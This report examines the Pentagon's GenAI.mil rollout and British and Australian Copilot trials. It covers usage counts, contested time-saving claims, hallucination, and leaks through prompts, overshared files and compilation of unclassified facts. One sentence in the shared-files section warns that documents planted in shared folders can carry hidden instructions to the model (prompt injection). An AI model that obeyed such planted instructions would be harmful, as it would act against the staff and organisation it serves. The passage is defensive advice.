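# Generative AI assistants for every member of staff in governments and armed forces: data security, errors in intelligence work, and oversight

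## What has been issued, to whom, and how it works

A general-purpose AI assistant is a chat tool that an employer issues to staff for drafting, research, summarising and coding. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a passage plausibly, and it answers questions in the same way. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense gave nearly its whole workforce, some three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, access to such an assistant through the website GenAI.mil. The department also goes by the name Department of War, which President Trump adopted by executive order in 2025, although an official change needs an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

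### From login to stored log

A staff officer writing a memo on a change to the travel rules could open GenAI.mil on her office computer and identify herself with her common access card, the department's smart identity card. Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, reported that users can reach the site only with this card and on the department's unclassified network, and that a green banner at the top reminds them what they may share there.

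The information users may share with a site depends on its Impact Level, the US defence grade for how sensitive the data on a cloud system may be. GenAI.mil has Level 5, which covers controlled unclassified information (CUI), meaning unclassified material that government rules still protect, such as export-controlled technical data. Level 6 covers Secret information. An officer who pastes a Secret paragraph into a Level 5 site causes a spillage, the term for putting information on a system not approved to hold it.

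Her request to the assistant is called a prompt. She may type just two sentences, or she may also upload last year's memo and the new regulation. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) lists file upload, web search, a "deep research" mode and chat histories that persist between sessions among the site's functions. She can also choose her model. A defence official in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) liked Google's Gemini for searching and OpenAI's ChatGPT for work on text.

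Before the model answers, the system may search the officer's own uploads, a shared document library or the web for passages that match the request. It gives these passages to the model with the prompt so that the model can answer from them. This step is called retrieval, or grounding. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO, is connecting Gemini to GAMECHANGER, a search engine that holds more than 50,000 defence policy documents. GAMECHANGER is probably the most useful source on the site for the officer with the travel memo.

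Google and a defence official gave nearly opposite accounts of how drawing on the web affects the tool's accuracy. At the launch, Google claimed that grounding in Google Search makes answers reliable and "dramatically reduces" the risk of hallucination, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025). A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. The official told DefenseScoop, in *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), that as far as they could tell, the tool drew by default on stored copies of web pages, which was "catastrophic for accuracy". A setting turned this off, but the official said the average user would not know to look for it. Earlier military assistants had drawn on documents that their users chose. Neither Google nor the official offered a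 measurement, and both claims can be true. Grounding gives the model text to copy from, so it is less likely to invent facts, but if it accurately copies an outdated web page, the resulting memo will still be wrong.

The model then writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It uses the prompt, the retrieved passages and what it has already written to compute a probability for every token that could come next, adds one of the likely ones to the text, and repeats. No step in this process checks the text against a record of true statements, so a memo can cite, in perfect official prose, a paragraph of a regulation that does not exist. The choice among likely tokens is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce a different memo on a second try.

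The draft appears on the screen, with citation markers beside material from the web and a reminder to double-check everything. The officer edits it and copies it into her own document. She apparently has to do this by hand, since one official complained to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that GenAI.mil could not work inside an inbox and gave other software no way to connect to it. The recipient sees an ordinary memo with an officer's name on it.

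The exchange stays in her chat history. eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers* describes safeguards that keep department data out of the training of Google's public models, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, reports the same of the military ChatGPT. At the launch, several service members and officials told DefenseScoop that they worried about suppliers training on department data and did not know where their queries went or who could see them. Some wanted clear guidance on logging and retention. The Pentagon office in charge did not answer the outlet's detailed questions before publication.

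### Earlier tools and the launch of GenAI.mil

The US military had used language models for more than two years by then. In August 2023 the department set up Task Force Lima to study the risks and uses of generative AI, while the services acquired their own assistants. The Air Force ran NIPRGPT, named after the unclassified network NIPRNet. It worked at Level 5, and users could enter CUI but not classified data, according to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT FAQ*. The Army had CamoGPT, and Ask Sage, a commercial platform, had users in several parts of the department.

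*Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from SOAA, an association for special operations personnel, puts the number of NIPRGPT users at about 700,000 and reports that the Army blocked the tool in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data governance. The Air Force shut NIPRGPT down on 31 December 2025. CamoGPT, which cannot reach the web but runs on SIPRNet, the Secret-level network, remained in use.

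In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. GenAI.mil opened on 9 December with the first of these companies' products, Google's Gemini for Government. Many staff learned of it from a pop-up, which some thought was a hacking attempt or a security test. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cleared up the confusion in an email telling every member of the department to log in, learn the tool and build it into their work immediately.

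A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that the product was one of the better models the military had received, if not the best, while a defence official said people were furious that it could do less than NIPRGPT. Staff were told to use the tool but received little training. The Pentagon had promised free courses for everyone, Federal Times reported that day, but a week later users described no formal training and little guidance beyond a ban on uploading personal data. By June 2026 some 50,000 people had signed up for courses, equal to about one in thirty of the tool's 1.5 million users, and others were on a waiting list, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*.

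DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* (2026) reports that five of the six military branches had made GenAI.mil their standard platform by early February. The Navy made it the mandatory platform for all the department's users, while the Army kept its older tools running alongside it. The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, continued developing its own assistant, Ask Hamilton.

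The site added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government, the military edition of Musk's chatbot, on 31 August 2026. Both have Level 5 approval. Later accounts agree that staff could not use Grok until August and that only an agreement was reached the previous December, although Breaking Defense (2026) reported in February that Grok had joined the site just before Christmas. Anthropic's Claude was also on the original list but never appeared on the site, because the company and the Pentagon fell out over limits on military use.

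Approval can take months. Work on a version of ChatGPT for CUI began in February, and an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July. A former defence official told Nextgov that the Defense Information Systems Agency first builds a separate environment for the model, with its own computing capacity and user records, while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could break in or the model could get out. These checks cover the system's security, not the accuracy of the memos it writes. Both OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they do not want the models on GenAI.mil used in combat; the site is for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

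### What the January 2026 strategy orders

Hegseth made GenAI.mil one of seven "Pace-Setting Projects" in the AI Acceleration Strategy, a memorandum he issued to commanders and agency heads on 9 January 2026. According to the official summary, the Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*, the project is meant to give personnel access to advanced generative models. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* puts the number of personnel at three million, and Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) adds that the project covers "all classification levels". So the goal is an assistant for everyone on every network, including the Secret and Top Secret ones.

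Several provisions encourage speed. The head of each project must show progress every month to the Deputy Secretary and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the first demonstrations are due in July 2026. A Barrier Removal Board also meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows delivery. New models must reach users within 30 days of their public release. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) calls this rule model parity. Under the memorandum, managers must also treat adoption rates as a decisive variable, and the public figures on GenAI.mil since then have mostly measured adoption.

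### Classified networks

The Department of War aims to offer AI at every classification level, but all three assistants on GenAI.mil are approved only up to Level 5. In May 2026 the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX, to deploy their AI at Levels 6 and 7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Level 7 supports highly restricted data. An official told the outlet that the department meant to extend GenAI.mil to both levels, but the announcement gave no date for when staff could use the models there.

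These agreements are separate from both the approval of the underlying cloud and the use of commercial models inside specialist classified software. Google's hosting system received Level 6 authorisation in May 2025, as Palmer (2025) announced for the company. This allows Google to hold Secret data but does not provide staff with an assistant. The use of commercial models in specialist software is well under way in the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters in September 2026 that Maven's users had tried both ChatGPT and Grok. But Maven has its own users, suppliers and security arrangements, and a clerk with an access card cannot log in to it from GenAI.mil. The clearest case of a general assistant on the Secret network is still the older CamoGPT.

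Michael has also explained that extending the service to Secret and Top Secret work takes time because that work needs a purpose-built cloud with no connection to other systems, so the department cannot just raise the classification of its existing cloud.

### How many people use it

Officials have published counts every month or two, but not all of them measure the same thing. Most are totals of unique users since launch, so someone who asked a single question in December counts the same as someone who asks twenty a day.

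The June figure caused the most confusion. Speaking at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Michael said that 1.5 million people out of 3.5 million were "using AI every day". Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported this as 1.5 million daily users, while DefenseScoop wrote only that 1.5 million personnel now used the platform. DefenseScoop's reading is much more likely. CDAO stated after six months of operation that over 1.6 million people "have used" the site, and Michael's number fits that series as a running total. The number of prompts also supports this reading. By late May, users had sent a little over 57 million prompts since the launch, or about 44 per user in more than five months. If 1.5 million people had each sent one prompt a day, they would have reached 57 million in 38 days.

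The total number of users then hardly changed over the summer. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put it near 1.7 million on 2 July, and MeriTalk (2026) quoted "more than 1.7 million unique users" from the Grok announcement two months later. In late September, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, gave a much larger figure of up to 2 million people a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The next day, Defense One's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported the figure without "up to".

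| Date in 2026 | Count | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 1.1 million | Unique users since launch | DefenseScoop |
| May | Over 1.3 million | Personnel who have used the site | Department of War |
| June | 1.5 million | Probably all users to date; some reports say daily users | DefenseScoop, Constantin |
| June, after six months | Over 1.6 million | Personnel who have used the site | CDAO |
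| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | Users | Kelley |
| 31 August | More than 1.7 million | Unique users since launch | MeriTalk |
| 23 September | Up to 2 million | People per week | MeriTalk |

The September figure can be right only if nearly everyone who had ever opened the site came back in a single week and about 300,000 new users joined them. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok may have attracted many people, but a change in counting method would explain the jump at least as well, so the August total is safer to use.

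The baseline figure is also doubtful. Michael and Stanley both say that only about 80,000 people in the department used AI before GenAI.mil, which makes the growth look roughly twentyfold. That is hard to reconcile with NIPRGPT alone having 700,000 users, unless the 80,000 were the people still active at the end of 2025, after the Army had blocked NIPRGPT. In that case, the comparison is between active users before GenAI.mil and everyone who has ever logged in to it.

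### Other governments

Civil services elsewhere have mostly begun with trials. In Britain, the Government Digital Service gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for three months at the end of 2024. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency had tested the same product with more than 7,000 staff in the first half of that year. In November 2025, the Australian government announced a plan to give every public servant access to generative AI. Copilot works inside Word, Outlook and Teams and retrieves from any emails and files its user has permission to open, so it has access to more of an organisation's records than a separate website where staff supply the documents themselves.

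American civilian agencies can buy access to Claude at a common discount. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) describes an agreement between Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, that takes 40% off the price of using Claude for agencies in all three branches and for state and local governments. An earlier offer gave eligible federal agencies access for $1 per user. Anthropic says around 500 federal, state and local bodies use Claude, but this count is unverified.

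### A tool for everyone and a tool for one job

Michael has compared GenAI.mil to a web browser and says the same rules apply to both. The comparison is fair for forbidden uses. But unlike a browser, which shows pages that somebody wrote and other people can look up, the assistant composes a new text for each request.

A better comparison is Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot for Army recruiters described in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. It draws on a curated collection of approved procedures, and recruiters ask it questions such as which waiver an applicant needs. The Army knows who its users are and roughly what they will ask, and the approved guidance contains the right answers, so someone could test the chatbot by asking it a few hundred questions and counting the mistakes.

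Nobody can list in advance who will use GenAI.mil and for what, because users set their own tasks. People with an access card include some who have worked with language models for years and, as one reservist told DefenseScoop, others with little or no exposure to them. In the first days they used it for award packages, performance reviews, standing procedures for an infantry company and a 60-day training plan. Some troops were already wondering whether the assistant should fill in the risk assessment for a rifle range or analyse the weather for a drone flight. Good results on award packages would be weak evidence that it can analyse weather. Memos also can't be checked against a model answer, since two sound memos on the same subject can differ in every sentence. The department can still test its models on samples of typical work, but only a person who reads a given memo with care can find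 out whether it is right. One official told DefenseScoop that, under a new rule, nobody on the official's own team may bring in a product that has not been through AI at least once.

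## What the assistants are used for and how much time they save

The argument for giving every member of staff an assistant is mostly that it would save time on paperwork. Armed forces and ministries produce so much routine text that saving a few minutes on each memo could free a lot of time, even if the assistant helped with nothing difficult. The British government has tried to measure the time saved, while the Pentagon has mostly given examples.

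### Recorded uses

Constantin lists job descriptions, meeting notes, budgets and after-action reports (records of what went well or badly in an exercise or operation) as uses of GenAI.mil, in addition to the award packages and performance reviews of its first days. DefenseScoop pictured a contracting officer at Fort Hood, Texas, who uses generative AI for contract support. GAMECHANGER, a search engine for policy research, was due to move to the site on 26 June 2026. In its notice of the move, CDAO (2026) claimed that GAMECHANGER often cuts research "from months down to hours", but gave no example or method.

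Britain's Department for Business and Trade, in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), asked staff to log every task they gave Microsoft 365 Copilot in one week, and 300 of them returned usable diaries covering 1,424 tasks. Almost two-fifths of these tasks were transcribing or summarising meetings (234), writing emails (167), or summarising emails or other messages (153). Only 114 were drafting a report or briefing.

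The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for former service members and pays them benefits. More than 50,000 of its staff similarly use Copilot Chat and other commercial products to transcribe meetings, draft documents, summarise reports, find information and write software, according to Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026).

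Graham (2026) reported in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* that the VA Office of Inspector General uses Copilot Chat to go through inspection data, including interview transcripts and questionnaire responses. Three months earlier, the office had criticised the VA's own use of such tools in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). TechTarget reported that thousands of health staff were using Copilot Chat and a second tool, VA GPT, but that the VA could not measure how widely they used them for clinical work. According to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*, the VA also could not identify which patient records staff had written with AI, so it could not check them for mistakes.

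The inspector general can reasonably hold both positions, because an inspector who doubts an interview summary can check the transcript, but a wrong sentence in a patient's notes may change the treatment before anyone rereads it.

### From 200 hours to five

The Pentagon's most striking claim about time came from Emil Michael, who said at the Hudson Institute on 12 June 2026 that an assistant can cut the work on a report to Congress from 200 hours of "staffing time" to five. He gave the figure of 1.5 million users in the same talk. He was speaking as an imagined employee who has to report to Congress every year, loads "all the papers" onto the assistant and has it write the draft. In the remarks that DefenseScoop quoted, Michael did not name a report or an office that had counted the hours, or say whether the five hours included checking the draft or whether anyone had compared it with earlier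 reports. His remark is better read as an illustration than as the established result Constantin presented.

The two numbers may not cover the same work. At the Pentagon, "staffing" a paper often includes sending it to every office that has to agree to it. If Michael's 200 hours included this and his five hours did not, much of the work would remain after the draft was finished. The budget office, for example, would still have to approve a paragraph about a budget line, even if an assistant wrote it in seconds.

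An anecdote from Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, is somewhat better evidence because it concerns an actual report. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Glassman had told a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil for a report it owed Congress. About a week later, the team came back and called the result its best report in five years. But Glassman did not identify the report, and the team was judging its own work. A week is also much longer than five hours, although nobody said how much of it the team spent on the report.

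*The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the department did not reply to a request for comment on its claims. Constantin noted in June that the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates or quality assessments for the site.

Reports to Congress would be a small part of the benefit even if Michael were right about all of them. Rogelberg cites a count by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, of about 1,400 mandatory defence reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. Saving 195 hours on each would free 273,000 hours a year, roughly the work of 140 full-time staff. If three million people each saved one minute per working day, that would free about 11 million hours a year, about 40 times as much. The case for issuing the tool to everyone therefore depends much more on emails and memos than on 200-hour reports.

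### The trials

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), the largest British trial, tried to measure these small savings. Staff in twelve government organisations received 20,000 licences, and 7,115 users answered a survey towards the end. They chose a band for the time Copilot saved them on an average day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts took the middle of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and got an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. 82% did not want to go back to working without Copilot.

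The average probably overstates the saving. Only 2% of respondents had not used Copilot, but about a fifth of all licence holders were inactive in a typical month, which suggests that people who had little use for it were less likely to respond. In the extreme case, if everyone who did not respond had saved nothing, the average would fall to about nine minutes. The Government Digital Service also did not compare licence holders with staff who had no licence, and could not establish what people did with the time they saved.

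The government was too generous when it told MPs in a written statement that the experiment had used "a robust methodology" (UK Parliament, 2025). The Government Digital Service itself warned readers to consider self-reported savings alongside other research on how reliable such figures are.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) added the missing comparison with staff who had no licence. It surveyed 1,716 of the 3,549 staff with licences and 2,535 colleagues without them. It then used regression, a statistical method, to adjust for differences such as job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The savings on searching for information (26 minutes) and writing emails (25 minutes) are each larger than this, so the 19 minutes is apparently an average over the tasks rather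 than their sum. Comparing it directly with the 26 minutes from the cross-government trial is therefore risky.

The comparison group makes this a better study, but it was not a strict experiment. Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, nobody had measured how long tasks took before the trial, and all the results came from surveys. Users also rated the quality of their own work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than non-users rated theirs, but no one else assessed the documents.

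Australia's trial ended before the British ones began, so the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) covers an even older version of the product. All these trials used models about two years older than those now on GenAI.mil. Newer models may well do better, but a 2024 survey can't be used to measure by how much.

### Where the diaries and the tests disagreed

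The Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 licences in the cross-government trial. About 70% went to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. Staff recorded in diaries how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it, and the difference was the raw saving.

The analysts then made two corrections. They counted the time spent as a loss if someone had thrown away what Copilot produced, or had done the task only because Copilot was there, however long it would have taken by hand. The corrections reduced the average saving from 1.5 hours to 1.3 for drafting documents, and from two hours to 0.6 for data analysis. Generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour.

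The department also watched six Copilot users and five non-users carry out set tasks. A second analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used the tool.

| Task | Accuracy with / without Copilot | Quality with / without | Time with / without (min:sec) | Corrected saving in the diaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 | 12:37 / 41:34 | 0.8 hours |
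| Writing emails | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 | 7:30 / 7:43 | 0.2 hours |
| PowerPoint slides | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 | 10:47 / 18:30 | None |
| Excel data analysis | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 25:01 / 20:33 | 0.6 hours |

Copilot helped most with summaries, making people more than three times as fast and more accurate. In their diaries, staff estimated that it saved them more than half an hour on data analysis, but in the observed test Copilot users were slower and made more mistakes than non-users. The email figures also conflict, because the reported saving of 0.2 hours is about 12 minutes, while non-users took less than eight minutes to write the whole email.

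With only eleven people in the test, one unusually good or bad participant could change any of these scores, and the department treats them only as a supplement to the diaries. The emails people write at work may also be longer than the ones in the test. But even honest diaries could be wrong, because respondents had to guess how long a task would have taken without Copilot, and an enthusiast will probably guess high. The form also asked for the answer in hours, an awkward unit for an email, and some respondents misread it and entered minutes.

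Even when users judge the time saved correctly, the quality of their work can also fall. The Copilot users finished their slides almost eight minutes sooner, but scored 1.5 for accuracy, while the others scored a perfect 5. A survey that measured only time saved would have counted this as a success. It would also have missed any time a colleague later lost finding out where a number came from, because the colleague would not have been surveyed. Users can report only the errors they notice, and 22% of the diarists said they had come across false or misleading information presented as fact, while 43% said they had not.

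The figures on checking time are also hard to interpret. Diarists spent less time on quality assurance than they would have without Copilot for 51% of emails, but more for 30% of slide decks. A shorter check could mean that the draft had few errors or that the reader trusted it too much.

The time saved does not capture every benefit. Neurodivergent staff were more likely than others to recommend Copilot, and a user with a hearing disability said they could now take a sip of water in a meeting without worrying about missing something. However, the department found no robust evidence that the time savings made it more productive, but it had collected little data on this. Colleagues without licences had noticed no change.

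### Calculating the net saving

A fair account has to subtract what the assistant costs other people from what it saves its user. For one document, the calculation is:

**net saving = D − C − (p × L)**

D is the drafting time saved and C is the extra time spent checking. The error rate, p, is the chance that the document goes out with a mistake it would not have contained without the assistant. L is the total hours of work such a mistake causes for everyone affected. More careful checking raises C and should lower p.

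The VA has published most of the inputs to the formula for one purpose-built system, which fills in forms about toxic exposure from veterans' records. Military Times reports an accuracy of 98.12% and an estimated saving of 54,581 hours on more than 181,000 forms, or about 18 minutes per form. If the accuracy rate refers to whole forms and the time spent checking has already been subtracted from the saving, about one form in 53 contains an error, and the system saves time overall as long as the average error takes less than 16 hours to resolve. Correcting a wrong date takes far less time than that, but resolving a wrongly refused benefit and the appeal that follows could easily take more.

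Some of the figures for a general assistant have to be invented. Suppose it saves 78 minutes, the 1.3 hours from the British diaries, on drafting a routine memo about parking permits. Checking takes an extra 15 minutes, one memo in twenty goes out with a new mistake, and each mistake takes two hours to fix, through phone calls and a corrected version. Fixing mistakes then takes an average of six minutes per memo (5% of 120), so the net saving is 78 − 15 − 6 = 57 minutes. If half the memos contained a mistake, the assistant would still save an average of three minutes per memo.

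Now suppose that an intelligence analyst uses the same tool to draft an assessment of the threat to a supply route, and again saves 78 minutes. She spends an extra hour tracing claims back to the original reporting, which reduces the error rate to one in fifty. But each mistake now wastes 200 hours, because other staff have to redo plans and briefings based on the assessment. The expected loss from errors is 2% of 12,000 minutes, or 240 minutes, so the net result is 78 − 60 − 240 = −222 minutes. The analyst saves 18 minutes of her own time, but her colleagues lose an average of four hours to errors. To break even, she would need an error rate of about one in 670. Hours are also a poor measure of L if a mistake sends a convoy down the wrong road.

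Analysts make mistakes without the assistant too, so p counts only the errors it adds. If it also prevents some, p can fall to zero or below, and a negative p would mean fewer errors in the assessment than without the assistant. The British test shows that this can happen, since report summaries were more accurate with Copilot than without. But slides and spreadsheets were less accurate with it, so p has to be measured for each kind of work.

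The analyst can also give the assistant only the parts of the job where a mistake would do little harm or be easy to see. In the British pilot, users who had Copilot improve the tone and grammar of emails they had already drafted did not encounter hallucinations.

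## How sensitive information leaks through prompts, files and permissions

Using an assistant only to improve the tone of an email may avoid hallucinations, but the user still has to give it the whole email. If the email contains a contractor's prices or a colleague's medical history, that information is now on a second system, which may store the prompt for months or years. Putting it there may already count as a spillage. Leaks can also happen without any mistake by the user. An assistant can find a file that someone shared too widely years ago, or a software fault can switch off a security control.

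### Pasting into a public chatbot

A public chatbot runs on its supplier's computers under the supplier's ordinary terms, so whatever staff paste into it leaves government systems. The best-known American case involves Madhu Gottumukkala, acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends federal civilian networks against hackers. Politico reported on 27 January 2026 that he had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer.

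CISA's acting chief had requested special permission to use the chatbot soon after he joined the agency in May 2025, according to ThreatBeat's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files*, which reposted Politico's story. Other employees of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, could not open it at the time. Four officials told Politico that none of the files he uploaded were classified, but some were marked "for official use only", which the government puts on sensitive material it does not want to release.

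Coyer reported in *Cyber chief turns to ChatGPT as public AI tools tempt executives* that the uploads triggered several security warnings. The warnings apparently did not stop the uploads. According to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, the department then reviewed whether the uploads had exposed government information.

CISA replied that Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT under a temporary exception. In an email quoted in IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* (2026), the agency said that he last used it in mid-July 2025 and that "some employees" had received the same exception. The email does not disprove the officials' account, which dated the warnings to August, although IBTimes UK treats it as if it did. The agency was defending its own director and released no logs with its statement.

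Senator Grassley (2026), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, sent Gottumukkala eight questions on 5 February. He asked for a copy of every uploaded document, the full findings of the review, and any guidance Gottumukkala had received on what he could upload. He also asked whether anyone had requested that OpenAI remove the files. That question matters most for limiting the damage, but deleting the chats might not have been enough. From May to September 2025, a court order in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* required OpenAI to keep consumer chats it would normally have deleted.

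The main control against this kind of leak is to block public chatbots on office computers, as CISA does by default. An exception leaves only the user's judgement, so it needs written limits on what the user may upload. Grassley asked whether any such limits existed.

Less senior staff have done the same without special permission. Some troops told DefenseScoop that before GenAI.mil they had used only public chatbots for administrative work, and one official worried that this had spilled data to commercial models.

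### Putting Secret facts into a Level 5 system

GenAI.mil is approved for CUI, so it could probably have held contracting papers like Gottumukkala's, but not Secret material. The Secret network is separate from the unclassified one, so staff cannot simply copy text across, but they can type in what they remember. An officer drafting an exercise plan on GenAI.mil might add a radar's true range from a Secret briefing that morning so that the plan makes sense.

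Staff have an incentive to put sensitive information in prompts because assistants usually give better answers when they have more detail. Tyler Saltsman, a former Army officer, told DefenseScoop that people naturally paste in too much, such as planning details, internal emails, or tactics and procedures, even on a military website. Saltsman's company sells the armed forces AI systems that can work without a cloud connection, so he has a commercial reason to say this, but he is probably right.

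The radar's range is then in the officer's prompt, her chat history, the system's logs and backups, and probably the draft. If she has copied the draft into a document and emailed it to six colleagues, the figure is in their inboxes too. After an ordinary email spill, security staff can start from the list of recipients. With an assistant, they also have to work out which later answers repeated the figure, because the model processes the earlier conversation again each time it replies.

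The controls are training, the banner at the top of the screen, and software that scans prompts for classification markings or patterns such as social security numbers. A scanner can easily catch a document with "SECRET" at the top of every page, but it will probably miss a radar's range that someone typed from memory, because the number looks like any other number.

Users also need rules they can follow. The early guidance for GenAI.mil banned personal data, but people soon used the site for award packages and performance reviews, which are about named individuals. A review that describes the only female helicopter pilot in a squadron identifies her even if the user leaves out her name and adds it afterwards.

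The number of users makes even a very low rate of mistakes matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one million people use an assistant each week, that each sends five prompts, and that one prompt in 100,000 contains something the system should not hold:

**1,000,000 × 5 ÷ 100,000 = 50 spills a week**

If GenAI.mil's million users sent five million prompts a week and one prompt in 100,000 caused a spill, there would be 50 spills a week, or 2,600 a year. Actual use was lower in the first months. Users had sent 57 million prompts by late May 2026, or about 2.4 million a week, which would mean 24 spills a week at the same rate. That rate is a guess, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. With five million prompts a week, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 500 spills a week, and a rate of one in a million would mean five.

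An organisation of three million could handle the clean-up even at 50 spills a week. At 20 hours per spill, it would take 1,000 hours a week, or the work of about 25 full-time staff. Unnoticed spills are more worrying. If scanners and honest users caught four out of five spills, ten a week would remain on the system, and after a year its logs would contain 520 pieces of information that nobody knew to protect.

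### Files that someone shared years ago

An assistant that searches an organisation's files can also expose information that its user never typed. Suppose that in 2023 a manager in a British ministry scores 40 people in the Leeds office for possible redundancy. She saves the spreadsheet in a folder called "Estates working papers". A colleague in finance cannot open the spreadsheet, so the manager gives everyone in the organisation access to the folder. The ministry later drops the redundancies, the manager moves to another job, and nobody restricts access again.

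Three years later, the ministry gives all its staff an assistant that can search shared folders. A clerk in Leeds has to write a short introduction to the office for new starters, and asks the assistant what the ministry has on file about it. The software then goes through four steps:

1. It searches an index of the ministry's files for passages about the Leeds office and finds the spreadsheet.
2. It checks whether the clerk has permission to open the spreadsheet. He does, because everyone does.
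3. It places the most relevant rows in front of the model, together with passages from other files.
4. The model writes that the office has 40 staff, that managers scored them for redundancy in 2023, and that the lowest score went to a man who sits two desks away from the clerk.

The permission check worked as designed, and the clerk did nothing wrong.

The ministry had arguably already leaked the spreadsheet in 2023, when the manager opened the folder to everyone. The clerk could have found it with an ordinary file search, but he would have needed a reason to search for redundancy scores and then to open a spreadsheet in a folder about buildings. For three years the file was safe in practice because nobody was looking for it. That protection ended when the ministry introduced the assistant.

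The best control is to correct the permissions before switching on the search. Administrators can list every folder that is open to the whole organisation, ask its owner whether it needs to be, and close it if nobody answers. This is tedious, because a ministry with 200,000 folders, 2% of them open to everyone, would have 4,000 to check, and many of the owners will have left. Until the work is done, administrators can keep the riskiest folders, such as those of personnel and legal teams, out of the index. They should also check who can add files to shared folders, since an outsider's document may contain hidden instructions to the model, an attack known as prompt injection.

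Copilot carries this risk because it searches the emails and files that its user can already open. GenAI.mil was less exposed at first because its users mostly chose and uploaded documents themselves. The official complained that it could not work inside an inbox. Adding that feature would be useful, but the tool would then rely on users' existing permissions, as Copilot does.

### Harmless facts that add up

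An assistant's answer can also be more sensitive than any of the documents it draws on. The term for this in US classification rules is compilation. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that the separate items do not, and that connection meets the standard for classification.

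For example, a base's shared files might include:

- a catering order for 300 extra people at a northern port in the second week of March
- a notice cancelling leave for one battalion that month
- a request for cold-weather clothing in the battalion's sizes
- a travel claim from two officers who visited the port in January

Clerks handle papers like these every day, and none of the four is secret. But if someone asks an assistant what the battalion is doing in March, the assistant may retrieve all four and reply that about 300 of the battalion's soldiers will probably arrive at the port in the second week. That reply gives the unit, place and week of a deployment, and it is now on an unclassified screen and in a chat history.

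Labels do not help much here. A system that sensibly gave each answer the highest label found on any of its sources would still label the answer "unclassified" in this case, because none of the sources has a higher label. Officials also cannot mark every dangerous combination in advance, since a collection of only 100 documents contains more than 3.9 million different groups of four.

People could always combine such facts by hand, and foreign intelligence services do so as part of their work. But this took time and some intention, and a person who spends an afternoon working out where a battalion is going probably realises that the result is sensitive. The assistant can do it in seconds for someone who only wanted to know whether to book the sports hall, and who may not realise that the answer is sensitive.

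Data bought from commercial vendors can also reveal sensitive details, particularly when combined with other datasets, according to Republic World's *US Intelligence Agency Under Attack*, which draws on CNN.

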